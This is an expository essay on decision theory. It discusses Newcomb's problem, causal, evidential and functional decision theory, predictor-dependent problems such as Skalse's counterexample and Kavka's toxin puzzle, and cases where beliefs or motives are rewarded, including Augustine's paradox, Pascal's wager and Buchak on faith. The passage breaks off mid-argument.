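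An agent can also score whole policies if it is given how the world responds to each one. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built learning programs that do this. Where such a program cannot assign probabilities to its hypotheses, it scores each policy by its result under the worst hypothesis. In a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the visible box and a possible $10 in the opaque one, it took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, the same threshold as EDT with these payoffs. The researchers supplied the payoffs, the accuracy and how the prediction depended on the program's policy, so it had nothing to learn. The test therefore shows that the program can represent Newcomb's problem, but not whether it could learn from experience that a correlation comes from a predictor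 rather than from something like a gene.

### A causal argument for one box

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal theorists should take one box on causal grounds alone. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but had come to find the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality "self-pitying".

His argument depends on separating two events that most causal diagrams combine. One is the act of taking the boxes. The other is the decision, by which he means the whole state of mind, including beliefs and desires, that ends in an intention. In Eells's picture, some unknown factor causes both the prediction and the decision, and the decision then causes the act. If you know your own state of mind, you should take both boxes. Spohn suggests that there may be no further factor, because the decision could itself be the common cause. The arrows would then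 run

- from the decision to the prediction
- from the decision to the act
- from the prediction and the act to the payoff

Deciding to take one box causes the predictor to put the million in it. CDT recommends the decision with the best effects, so it recommends one-boxing, without any backward causation. If the causal diagram omits the decision, an arrow seems to run from the act back to the prediction, but the two are linked only because the decision causes both.

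Spohn compares three stories about smoking. If smoking causes cancer, you should not smoke. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, you should smoke, since abstaining would not remove the gene. If the *desire* to smoke causes cancer independently of smoking, you should not smoke, and if you are rational you will not want to. He thinks Newcomb's problem is like the third story and the chewing-gum case is like the second, so under his version of CDT you should take one box and chew the gum.

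The predictor acts before you start deliberating, so your decision seems to come too late to cause the prediction. Spohn replies that you may have been committed to one box all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberation only reveals this to you. He compares it to your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you held before anyone asked. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. He thinks it works better for Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which someone is paid for forming an intention ahead of time. Neal objects that people can reconsider a long-held view and reach a different conclusion. If they can, a commitment you held at the time of the prediction may differ from the decision you make in front of the boxes.

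Spohn's diagram resembles the one in TDT, since both have a single node that leads to the prediction and the act. But his node is a state of the agent's mind at a particular time, so it can affect only what comes later, while TDT's node is the output of a computation, which isn't located in time. TDT can therefore recommend one box to someone who makes up her mind at the last minute, and it can recommend cooperating with a distant twin who has never been in contact with her. Spohn's theory can do neither, but it doesn't need an account of what would follow if a function had a different output. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, takes a position between the two theories and reaches one-boxing by adding non-causal knowledge to an ordinary causal model.

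Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) argue in *The philosopher's paradox* that the prediction and the choice can have a common cause even if the person doesn't decide early. A rational person's attitudes are coherent over time, they argue, so her psychological make-up shapes both what the predictor sees and what she later chooses. They compare this to a golf swing. The ball has already gone when the golfer follows through, yet golfers who leave out the follow-through hit bad shots, because it is part of the same movement as the strike. A golfer with a sore shoulder who reasoned that she gains by stopping at that point, whether or not she has hit the ball well, would play badly all day. They likewise deny that a one-boxer who got $1,000,000 would have got $1,001,000 if she had taken both boxes.

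The comparison is weakest in the case that matters most, that of a participant who first considers the question after the boxes are full. The golfer plays badly because she already intends to stop her swing before she hits the ball, and that intention spoils the first half of the swing. The participant has no such intention while the predictor is examining her. The predictor sees her character, which a causal theorist will treat like the gene, as something that was in place before she chose and that her choice cannot alter.

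### What a statistical predictor could do

Neal thinks these disputes go on because people imagine the predictor too vaguely. He describes one that someone could build today with enough money and few scruples. It sorts people into categories by facts such as schooling, birthplace and brain volume, and bases its predictions on how often people in each category take one box.

Suppose that 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor predicts the majority choice in each group, it is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make the two rates equal, it can predict one-boxing for everyone in the second group and for a random 13.9% of the first. It is then right about 77% of the time for both. To gather the figures, it would have to deceive its early subjects about its record until the accuracy it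 announced matched the accuracy it could achieve. Such a predictor could have worked even with the responses in Shafir and Tversky's experiment. Looking back, they found that a simple rule based on earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers, though this is probably too high, since they chose the rule to fit the same 40 people.

At 77% accuracy, EDT values one box at $770,000 and both at $231,000. Neal argues for taking both, using what he calls an *impersonal* Newcomb problem. A predictor estimates, from a sample, how many adults in Toronto would take only the opaque box. If most of them would, it fills the box for every participant, and otherwise it leaves every box empty. You know that the proportion is either 80% or 20%, you start by thinking these equally likely, and you regard yourself as a typical Torontonian. If you take one box,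 the probability that most people would do the same is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, if you take both boxes there is an 80% chance that your opaque box is empty. EDT therefore values one box at $800,000 and both at $201,000. Yet everybody's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers in the same game. One-boxers therefore can't defend their choice by pointing out that they end up richer. Two-boxers expect to be poor only because they take their own choice as a sign of what most people do.

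Neal views the Prisoner's Dilemma between similar strangers in the same way and recommends defecting. A player's own choice also provides less evidence the more she already knows about how people like her choose. Neal calculates that, with payoffs like those in Newcomb's problem, EDT stops recommending cooperation once a player knows as much as if she had watched about 1,000 people like herself choose, with half cooperating and half defecting.

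He then returns to the ordinary problem by imagining a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The two groups eat different food, attend different churches and grew up with different books, and any of these differences might influence how people think about the boxes. The predictor may use church records, library loans or bowling scores, and you don't know which. If you knew all the causal links between your choice and the prediction, Neal argues, you would see that you should take both boxes, just as you should smoke when a gene causes the cancer. Since this is true of every set of links you might discover, you should also take both when you don't know the links.

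Ahmed would reject this last step for the reason he gave about genetic tests. The impersonal version also lacks a feature of the ordinary problem that one-boxers care about, that people who take one box end up richer on average. But EDT recommends one-boxing even without that feature, so anyone drawn to EDT because one-boxers end up richer needs another reason to follow it there.

FDT's answer to the impersonal problem depends on the people in the sample. If their choices resemble yours only because of a coincidence of upbringing, FDT recommends taking both boxes. If enough of them reasoned just as you do, your decision function helped determine which group was the majority. Taking one box then costs $1,000 for a chance at $1,000,000, so it is worthwhile if there is more than a one in a thousand chance that reasoners like you tipped the majority.

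### When you might be the simulation

Neal argues that statistics about other people could never make a predictor right 99.99% of the time, because a choice may depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks. The predictor would have to simulate your thoughts in detail. Neal assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, in which anything that carries out the right mental processes has a mind, so the simulation would be conscious. As you deliberate, you therefore cannot tell whether you are the real participant or the simulated one.

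This changes what your choice can cause. If you are real, taking one box instead of two loses $1,000. If you are the simulation, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. With an equal chance of being either, and assuming you want the real participant to do well, the causal advantage of taking one box is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends one box, even if you think it unlikely that you are the simulation. If s is the probability that you are, one-boxing is better when $1,000,000s is more than $1,000(1 − s), that is, when s is above about 0.1%. The predictor's accuracy does not affect this calculation, because CDT counts only what this version of you causes. On EDT the advantage of one-boxing is $999,000 multiplied by the accuracy, or nearly twice the advantage on CDT, because your choice is also evidence of what the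 other version does.

A simulation that didn't care about the real participant would have no reason to help, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. The same issue arose with the simulated victim in Bomb. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre and perhaps incoherent. A person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about exactly who she is now would have no reason to care about her own future either.

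The two versions do not have to make the same choice. Suppose the predictor runs three imperfect simulations and goes with the majority. If every version of you chooses at random, taking one box with a probability of about 99.98%, the real you can expect $1,000,000.08. The extra eight cents come from the rare cases where the real you takes both boxes and most of the simulations take one. A policy that treats all the versions as one person making one choice cannot achieve this small gain.

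Schwarz imagines an experiment that could raise a similar doubt. You take a pill that stops you from forming memories for a few minutes, then choose between one box and two on behalf of your favourite charity. The transparent box holds $10. The experimenter tells you that you faced the same choice yesterday, and that the opaque box holds $1,000 if you took only that box then. Schwarz offers this as a realistic Newcomb problem. But if the experimenter gave you the same speech on both days, you could not be sure which day it was. A causal agent who thought there was more than a 1% chance that it was the first day should take one box, because her choice might put $1,000 in tomorrow's opaque box.

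Neal concludes that CDT is right in every version, and that one-boxers have carried over an intuition from the simulated case to the statistical one. On both his view and FDT, you should take both boxes if the predictor relies on bare statistics and one box if the predictor simulates you. The two views differ when the simulation reproduces your reasoning without being conscious. Neal would treat this like the statistical case and take both boxes, because you would know that you were not the simulation. Under FDT, you should take one box as long as the simulation computes the same function as you, whether or not it is conscious. It may be hard to say whether a simulation computes the same function, but saying whether it is conscious is at least as hard.

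### Imposing a theory on a population

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that people who call one decision theory better than another seldom say how they are measuring it. He proposes a measure and a new theory. He starts from a reading of CDT in which an agent picks the act with the best average effect in the population. Under his *personal decision theory*, she instead picks the act she expects to have the best effect on herself. If chewing gum helped 60% of people and harmed the other 40%, everyone in a population that followed the averaging version of CDT would chew, and 40% would be harmed. People who followed personal decision theory and understood their own bodies would chew only if it helped them.

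The new theory is closer to CDT than it seems, because CDT as most philosophers state it already uses the agent's own probabilities, which reflect whatever she knows about her own case. Sjölander suspects that some earlier writers had this personal reading in mind, but says he found no clear statement of it.

He measures a theory by imagining a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow it, for instance through education, and asking how well people would do on average. He proves that, under two assumptions, personal decision theory is at least as good as any other. The first is that agents' beliefs about the relevant effects are correct. For personal decision theory, this means that each agent knows exactly what each act would bring her, so it is not surprising that she does well. The second is that a theory affects people's welfare only through the acts it recommends, which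 would be false if, say, following CDT made people miserably introspective.

Newcomb's problem can violate the second assumption, because the predictor may detect which theory a person follows and fill the box accordingly. Personal decision theory and CDT both recommend taking two boxes, and Sjölander assumes that the predictor treats followers of the two theories alike. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when the policy-maker switches people from EDT to CDT. The switch gains each of them $1,000 from the visible box and costs them an average of Δ × $1,000,000 from the opaque one, so it pays only if Δ is below 0.001.

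If the predictor uses only age, sex and schooling, which the switch doesn't change, Δ is zero and CDT wins by $1,000. If it can detect the new way of thinking with 99% accuracy, Δ is 0.98 and EDT wins by $979,000. But the policy-maker acts before the prediction, so a two-boxer can agree that schools should train students to be one-boxers in the second case and still hold that a graduate facing the boxes should take both.

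## When the reward goes to a belief, a motive or a way of deciding

Sjölander's proof assumed that a decision theory affects people's welfare only through the acts it recommends. This assumption fails if a predictor rewards people for how they decide, what they intend, why they act or what they believe. Some cases of this kind are deliberately artificial, but others come from religious teachings that billions of people have accepted.

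### Predictors that single out one theory

A commenter under *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* describes a version of Newcomb's problem aimed at TDT. The predictor announces that it has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the simulated agent took one box. A real TDT agent runs the same computation as the simulation, so she gets $1,000,000 if she takes one box and $1,000 if she takes both. She therefore takes one. Everyone else can work out that the simulated agent did the same and that the million is there, so they take both boxes and get $1,001,000. If the visible sum were $900,000, the TDT agent would still take one box, and everyone else would get $1,900,000.

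A harsher version has ten boxes, and you may take one. The predictor works out how likely a TDT agent is to take each box and puts $1,000,000 in the least likely one, choosing the lowest number if there is a tie. A TDT agent does best by picking at random, with equal odds for each box, which gives her a 10% chance of getting the money. All ten boxes then tie, so the money is in box 1, and everyone else foresees this and takes it. With a thousand boxes, her chance falls to 0.1% and theirs stays at 100%.

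She might try to escape by running a slightly altered version of TDT and proving that her decision is separate from the simulated agent's. But agents who separate their decisions so easily would lose their reason to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the predictor could simulate the altered version next time.

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) shows how to construct, for any decision theory XDT, a problem on which XDT loses. You may take either a transparent box holding $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and holds $2,000 otherwise. You know all of this.

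| What XDT permits | In the opaque box | XDT's followers get | Someone else could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 for certain |

In every row, someone who ignores XDT can do better than XDT guarantees its followers. Adding a special instruction for this problem gives a new theory, XDT+, but the same recipe then produces a problem for XDT+. So no theory can guarantee that its followers will do at least as well as everyone else in every problem of this kind.

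Two-boxers explain why they end up with less money in Newcomb's problem by saying that one-boxers had better options. Skalse points out that this defence doesn't work here, because the boxes hold the same amounts whoever is choosing. Whoever fills the boxes only has to work out what XDT recommends, and doesn't have to predict the player.

Suppose XDT is FDT. If an FDT agent's decision function returned "opaque", the opaque box would be empty, so she takes the $1,000. No other output would get her more money, and in that sense she has chosen correctly. Skalse objects that the person who takes the $2,000 has presumably chosen correctly too, so what is rational in a given situation would depend on which theory the chooser follows. Skalse suspects that this reply amounts to saying that the two people face different problems.

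Whether the two people face the same problem depends on what makes two problems the same. The boxes are physically identical for both, and both observe the same things. But if they know which theories they follow, they assign different probabilities. A follower of XDT who learned that she was going to take the opaque box would infer that XDT permits it and that the box is empty, while the other person would infer neither. If two people face the same problem only when they assign the same probabilities to everything, nobody has outperformed XDT on the same problem. But then an evidential theorist and a causal theorist who know their own theories also face different problems in Newcomb's case, because each can predict her own choice and so infer what is in the box. One-boxers who adopt this standard can no longer defend their theory by pointing out that they end up richer than two-boxers.

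### Can "fair" exclude these cases?

A commenter imagined a $100 prize for agents unlike the best possible decision-maker, and argued from this that no theory can be optimal. One reply was that an agent who earns the $100 must have done worse in some other game, so a theory could still be the best across all the problems an agent is likely to meet.

Another commenter tried letting the agents choose at random, which narrows the gap between followers of the best theory and everyone else but doesn't close it. In this version, the agents choose between $1 and a prize. The prize is worth $100 if a simulated follower of the best theory takes the $1, and $2 otherwise. The theory's followers do best by taking the $1 about 49.5% of the time, which earns them about $26 on average. Everyone else does best by always taking the prize, which earns them about $50.50 on average.

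*How can we compare decision theories?* gives a simpler version, in which followers of one theory make decision A in some scenario and followers of another make decision B. A predictor then offers everyone a choice between $1,000 and an envelope that contains $1,000,000 only if the person choosing would have made decision B. The post concludes that one theory can be better than another only for a particular class of problems.

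An FDT agent can partly protect herself if she knows that such an offer may follow. Having chosen B is worth an extra $999,000 when the offer comes, so if k is the probability of the offer, she should choose B whenever k × $999,000 is more than B costs her in the first scenario. She loses out only if she had too little reason to expect the offer. She cannot protect herself this way against the $100 prize, because it goes to whoever differs from the best decision-maker, whatever the best decision-maker does.

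A rule that counts only behaviour in the dilemma at hand excludes the envelope as well as the $100 prize. It does not exclude Skalse's boxes, because everyone who takes a given box gets what is in it. The LessWrong commenter who described the simulated TDT agent proposed stricter conditions for a fair problem. Agents must start with the same knowledge whatever their source code is, and agents who make the same decisions must get the same results at every stage. The commenter thought the TDT case violates the second condition, because a TDT agent who took both boxes would get only $1,000, while anyone else who did so would get $1,001,000. But a TDT agent never takes both boxes, and the commenter doubted whether it means anything to say what she would get if she did.

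FDT's own notion of dependence makes the claim meaningful, if logical counterfactuals make sense at all. For each possible answer, we could ask what an agent would get if her decision function returned it, and call a problem fair only if the result is the same for every agent. Skalse's problem is unfair by this standard, because returning "opaque" would get an XDT agent nothing and other agents $2,000. Newcomb's problem is fair, because the predictor models whoever is playing. But a causal theorist has no reason to accept the standard, because it assumes that the contents of a box that has already been filled can depend on the answer the agent is about to give, which she denies.

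Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Functional Decision Theory* that someone can always construct a dilemma that rewards a bad theory. They think we may dismiss such a result when we have independent evidence that the winning theory is bad. Choosing alphabetically, for example, gives poor results in almost every other dilemma. We have no such evidence in Skalse's problem, because the winner could follow XDT in every other choice she makes.

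A claim restricted to fair problems may also be less impressive than it sounds. *LDT and everything else can be irrational* argues that no agent is rational in every problem. LDT, or logical decision theory, is the family that includes TDT, UDT and FDT. One response is that these theories are still probably the best for fair problems. A commenter objects that if playing against an LDT agent counts as unfair, LDT agents should be excluded from the comparison too, since otherwise LDT would be declared the winner of a contest whose rules exclude it.

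### The toxin puzzle

In Skalse's problem, the player's own state of mind has no effect on the boxes. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes a billionaire who pays for a state of mind directly. He offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if a brain scanner shows that, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours earlier, and you may change your mind.

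It sounds like easy money, but Kavka thought that a rational person could not get it. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka’s Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and nothing you do then will make any difference to that.
2. You will therefore have no good reason to drink the toxin, and the pain will be a good reason not to.
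3. You know this tonight.
4. You cannot intend to do something if you believe that you will have no good reason to do it and a good reason not to.
5. So you cannot form the intention, and you will not get the money.

*So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* describes this conclusion about ordinary rational agents as widely, though not universally, accepted.

Suppose that you would pay $1,000 to avoid the day of illness. The possible results are then these:

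| | You intended to drink | You did not intend to drink |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | $999,000 | −$1,000 |
| Don't drink | $1,000,000 | $0 |

In the afternoon, not drinking is better by $1,000 in both columns, so a causal agent will not drink. If she understands herself, she knows this at midnight, so she cannot sincerely intend to drink and gets nothing. She would hire someone to force her to drink the toxin, but Kavka rules out such arrangements.

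An FDT agent can form the intention if what she intends at midnight depends on what she would do in the afternoon. To know whether she will drink, she has to work out what her decision function outputs when the money is in the bank and the vial is in her hand. If it outputs "drink", she can intend to drink, the scanner detects the intention, and she ends up with $999,000. If it outputs "don't drink", she cannot intend to drink and gets nothing. FDT therefore recommends drinking, for the same reason it recommends paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker.

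FDT recommends drinking the toxin even if the scanner is imperfect, as long as people who would drink are at least a tenth of a percentage point more likely to pass the scan than people who would not. If the scanner only detected a feeling of resolve that was unrelated to what people would later do, FDT would recommend not drinking.

The best result in the table, $1,000,000 and no pain, goes to someone who sincerely intends to drink and then changes her mind. She does better than the FDT agent because she is wrong at midnight about what she will do. An agent who can accurately foresee her own choices cannot get this result on purpose.

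Gauthier's test for plans also favours drinking, since intending to drink and then drinking is $999,000 better than doing neither. Levy says this kind of solution relies on a principle like Gauthier's earlier one about dispositions, but applied to intentions. The principle is that a rational intention makes the intended act rational, provided circumstances turn out as expected.

One defence of the principle treats the intention as a promise to yourself. Levy answers that a promise to yourself for money creates no moral duty. It gives you at most a practical reason to serve your long-term interests, and in the afternoon you serve them best by avoiding the pain. Levy also holds that Gauthier's argument fails to rule out that it can be rational to make yourself someone who will act irrationally, as in Parfit's robbery case.

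*Abraham, Isaac, and the toxin* (2022) finds the same structure in the Bible story in which God commands Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, then stops him at the last moment. On this reading, Abraham had a reason to intend to kill Isaac but no reason to kill him. In one version, Abraham could not have formed the intention, so the story is impossible. That version seems to require Abraham to know that the intention would be enough. The billionaire explains his rules to you, but God told Abraham to perform the sacrifice, so Abraham could believe he had a reason to go through with it.

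### Augustine's Paradox

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that his main reason for wanting a new answer to Newcomb's problem was that rational agents should win. Phil Goetz soon replied with a problem and named it Augustine's Paradox, after the saint's prayer to be made chaste, but not yet.

In many forms of Christianity, a person's eternal fate depends on the state of their soul when they die. Someone who has sinned all their life can still be saved by sincere repentance in the final minutes, as the thief crucified beside Jesus was. A self-interested person would therefore seem to do best by living selfishly and repenting at the end. But repentance that is part of such a plan does not count. The best life is a selfish one with no intention to repent, followed by a repentance that is completely sincere. (Churches disagree about much of this, and some hold that a saved person can never be lost. The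 paradox needs only the claims about late repentance.)

Suppose that heaven is worth 100, a lifetime of selfish living is worth 10, and missing heaven is worth nothing. The results are then:

| Life | Value |
|---|---|
| Selfish, with no repentance | 10 |
| Selfish, with repentance planned for gain | 10 |
| Devout throughout | 100 |
| Selfish, with sincere repentance that nobody planned | 110 |

Goetz thought that no rational strategy wins here, but that an emotional one does. People who hardly think about the distant future and then become terrified on their deathbeds can get 110.

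An agent who follows TDT or FDT can't get 110 by aiming for it. An FDT agent compares policies, and if she picks "live selfishly, then repent" for its apparent payoff of 110, her repentance is part of a plan for gain and she gets only 10. She can foresee this, so she chooses devotion and gets 100, provided God accepts devotion that began as a calculation. If God rejects it, she gets 10 for a selfish life and nothing for a devout one.

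The planner and the unplanned penitent both live selfishly and repent at the end, yet the planner gets 10 and the penitent gets 110. The problem is therefore not decision-determined, and Yudkowsky's theories come with no guarantee for it. Goetz anticipated the complaint that the problem is unfair. He replied that billions of people have believed they face it, and that Yudkowsky had said problems in nature need not be fair. If rationality always wins, Goetz argued, it must win in every world that might be real, including one with this God.

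That objection refutes the slogan that rational agents always win, but not the weaker claim that no strategy someone could *choose for its results* does better than the rational one. An FDT agent who gets 100 has done as well as anyone can by choosing a strategy for its results.

She could also live selfishly and hope to repent later. Let u be the probability that someone who lives selfishly will repent sincerely without having planned to. A selfish life is then worth 10 + 100u, which is more than 100 only if u is above 90%. Anyone that confident of repenting almost has a plan to repent, and a strict God might count the expectation itself against her.

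Goetz also considered whether a person could change how much she identifies with her future self, so that heaven begins to matter to her only a few hours before death, when repenting becomes the sensible choice. Goetz rejected this because someone who cared so little about her own future would probably have a bad life. The plan would also fail if God looked into why she had changed herself.

### Remorse that someone arranged in advance

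Mawson (2023), in *On the prudence of adopting a ‘Sin now; repent later’ policy*, asks whether the planner's strategy could ever be prudent. He calls it "Bartianism", after Bart Simpson, who intends to live a life of sin and then repent on his deathbed.

Mawson argues that God cannot accept regret that comes only from self-interest. If God pardoned people for being sorry that their sins would bring them punishment, a pardoned sinner would have enjoyed the sins without being punished and would have nothing to be sorry about. The regret would vanish and the punishment would return, which would bring back the regret, and so on forever. The sorrow that does count is sorrow because the act was wrong, which Mawson calls *remorse*. He contrasts it with the regret of a murderer who deeply wished he had not killed his neighbours, apparently only because he was going to prison.

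But remorse can be real even if the person who feels it arranged to feel it. Mawson imagines a pill that perfects your memory and sharpens your conscience. You carry it all your life and swallow it on your deathbed, and within a moment you are sorry for everything, for the right reasons. No such pill exists. He suggests that a believer could instead pray for God to make her feel the wrongness of what she has done, which God might or might not do.

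Under Goetz's rule the pill is useless, because the repentance is still part of a plan. If God asks only why the person is sorry now, the pill works. The planner then gets 110 minus whatever the remorse costs her, and she must also survive long enough to take the pill. Let d be the probability that she dies too soon, and r the pain of the remorse. Her plan is worth

10 + (1 − d) × (100 − r)

This is better than a devout life when d is below 10% if the remorse is painless, but never if the remorse is as bad as the selfish life was good. Purgatory, where Catholics expect repentant sinners to receive a limited punishment, could also cancel the gain. So could the Last Judgment, if facing one's sins there hurts enough. Mawson leaves open whether it would, but he doubts that someone who once stole a paperclip from work would do more than wince.

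Mawson also doubts that constantly looking for profitable sins is worth the trouble. He compares it to studying 10,000 unsolicited business offers by email to find the one that would make money. He thinks the strategy is much harder to refute when someone notices a rare profitable sin without looking for one. His example is a man who could save his family from years of hardship by paying a builder in cash and helping him evade tax.

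These cases show that a motive can be the output of a decision only indirectly, when an agent chooses an act because of the motive it will cause. Taking a pill, saying a prayer and keeping certain company are such acts, and any of the theories, including CDT, can evaluate them. An agent cannot produce the motive directly by concluding that having it would be rewarded, because the conclusion "be sorry because it was wrong" would then rest on the reward and not on the wrong.

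Treating the motive as an output of the decision function doesn't help either. An FDT agent asks, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?" Being sorry without having calculated would require a different process. A parent or a designer could create someone who will live selfishly and then have an honest change of heart. That person could get 110, but she could not give herself the same history by choosing it.

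### Beliefs that make themselves true

Some beliefs benefit the believer even if he adopts them for the sake of the benefit. The psychologist and philosopher William James imagined a climber in the Alps whose only escape from a ledge is a dangerous leap across a chasm. If he trusts himself, whatever his reason, his feet will be steady enough to get him across. If he dwells on his doubts, he will hesitate, jump badly and fall. James concluded that the climber should believe what he wishes to be true, because the belief helps to make it true.

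The philosopher Hilary Greaves later gave a precise version of the case, called Leap. Bob stands at the edge of a chasm. His *credence* that he will get across is the probability he assigns to it. If he jumps with credence x, his chance of success is also x. What credence should he have if he wants only to be accurate?

A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. *Accuracy and the Imps*, a reply to Greaves, calls the average of these squared differences over a set of propositions the Brier score. Bob succeeds with probability x, and his error is then (1 − x)². He fails with probability 1 − x, and his error is then x². His expected error is

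x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x)[(1 − x) + x] = x(1 − x)

This is zero when x is 0 or 1, and greatest, at 0.25, when x is one half. Bob can be perfectly accurate by being sure that he will fall or by being sure that he will make it. A concern for truth gives him no reason to prefer either belief, so he can choose to be sure that he will make it because he wants to live.

Bob's evidence does not settle which credence he should have, because every credence matches the chance that it creates. Suppose he has credence x and compares it with another credence y, while holding his chance of success fixed at x. The expected error of y is x(1 − y)² + (1 − x)y², which is smallest when y equals x. Whatever credence he has therefore looks most accurate to him, even one half, which gives him the worst expected error. He can see that certainty is more accurate only if he lets the chance change along with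 the credence.

In real cases, confidence seldom has so much effect. Suppose instead that Bob's chance of success rises steadily from 20% if he is sure that he will fall to 80% if he is sure that he will make it. His chance is then 0.2 + 0.6x, where x is his credence that he will make it. Only a credence of one half matches the chance it creates. Certainty of success would still give him the best chance of surviving, and it has a lower expected error (0.20) than a credence of one half (0.25). But if Bob understood the situation, he would know that people as sure as he is fall one time in five, so he could stay certain only by ignoring what he knows.

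In another of Greaves's examples, the reward for a false belief is accuracy about other things. Emily can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out. If she is certain that there is one, each of the ten has a one-half chance of coming out.

- If she believes what she sees, her error about the first child is 0. She can do no better than a credence of one half about each of the others, which adds 10 × 0.25 = 2.5.
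- If she denies what she sees, her error about the first child is 1. She can then be certain, and right, about the other ten, so her total error is 1.

Someone who only wanted to minimize her total error should therefore deny that there is a child in front of her. Most people find this absurd, which suggests that rational belief does not work like rational action. We assess a belief by the evidence for it, and a reward for holding the belief is not evidence, even when the reward is more true beliefs. Like someone offered a million dollars to believe that the sky is green, Emily can see that the belief would be rewarded, but also that it is false.

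### Pascal's advice and the rival god

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, had a practical suggestion for people in this position. In his wager, he argued that believing in God is the better bet even for someone who doubts that God exists, because the believer gives up a little and stands to gain eternal happiness. Pascal imagined a listener who accepted this reasoning and still could not believe. He advised the listener to copy people who had overcome the same difficulty. They began by acting as if they believed, taking holy water and having masses said, and belief followed naturally.

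In this advice, belief is the effect of a series of acts, as remorse is the effect of taking Mawson's pill. Let p be the probability that God exists and rewards believers, and c the probability that the religious habits produce belief. With the values used for Augustine's Paradox, taking up the habits is worth 100pc and carrying on as before is worth 10, so the habits are the better bet if pc is more than 0.1. Someone who puts p at 20% should take them up if they work more than half the time.

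Pascal took the happiness to be infinite, which makes the habits the better bet for any p and c above zero. But the philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that other choices then have infinite expected value too. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to take up religion halves the chance of the reward, but the expected value is still infinite. The same is true for someone who lives selfishly and has a one in a million chance of repenting. Expected value therefore gives no reason to prefer devotion to these alternatives.

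The other well-known objection is that a different god might have different rules. Suppose there is a probability q that the true god gives heaven to people who refuse to believe without good evidence, and shuts out believers. Belief is then worth 100p, and unbelief is worth 10 + 100q, so belief is the better bet only if p exceeds q by more than 0.1. If heaven is infinite, both options have infinite value for any p and q above zero, and comparing their expected values again gives no reason to choose either one. Defenders of the wager can answer that a god who rewards unbelief is much less likely than the God of an established religion. That may be right, but they then have to argue about the evidence for different gods, which the infinite reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

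A rival god could also accept ordinary believers and reject only those who came to believe because of the wager. James thought that if we were in God's place, we would probably enjoy denying such people their reward. Pascal could reply that after years of attending Mass, the convert's belief is as real as anyone else's, and that he may hardly remember the bet. His reward would then depend on whether God judges his present belief or his original reason for seeking it.

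## Is one-boxing an act of faith?

A one-boxer gives up a visible $1,000 for the sake of an unseen $1 million. To some people this looks like religion. One commenter under *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* describes one-boxing as "basically knuckling under to the supposed power of the predictor" and is not surprised that theists favour it. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what faith is.

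### What faith commits a person to

The philosopher Lara Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, gives a definition precise enough to apply to the boxes. A person has faith that some claim X is true, expressed by an act A, if

- she does A
- A is a risk on X, meaning that she prefers A to some alternative if X is true and prefers the alternative if X is false
- she would rather commit herself to A now than look at more evidence about X and then decide

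The definition does not require her to be more confident than her evidence warrants. Buchak also rejects the idea that faith means acting as if you were certain, because a believer would then have to stake $1 million to win a penny if God exists. Someone who was certain would be taking no risk. For Buchak, faith goes beyond the evidence because the person decides to stop looking for more. If a husband finds an envelope that would reveal whether his wife has been unfaithful, he shows faith in her by leaving it shut. He could open it to convince other people and still have faith in her, as long as his own conduct did not depend on what was inside.

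So two people can do the same thing for the same stakes, one with faith and one without. Suppose Ann and Erin are both 90% confident that Dan can keep a secret. Ann shows faith in Dan by telling him hers without checking further. Erin doesn't show faith in him, because she asks a third party about him and gets a good report before telling him hers.

Ann's choice seems to conflict with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. For someone who maximises expected utility, free evidence never makes a decision worse on average, and it improves the decision if some possible result would change what she does. So it makes sense for her to decline evidence only if it would not change her act or if getting it would take money, time or something else she values.

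Both can be true of Ann. In Buchak's sample figures, the act is worth 10 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, while the alternative is worth 1 either way. On these figures Ann should tell Dan her secret as long as she is more than 10% confident in him. Suppose the third party judges people correctly nine times in ten. A bad report would lower her confidence only to

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 50%

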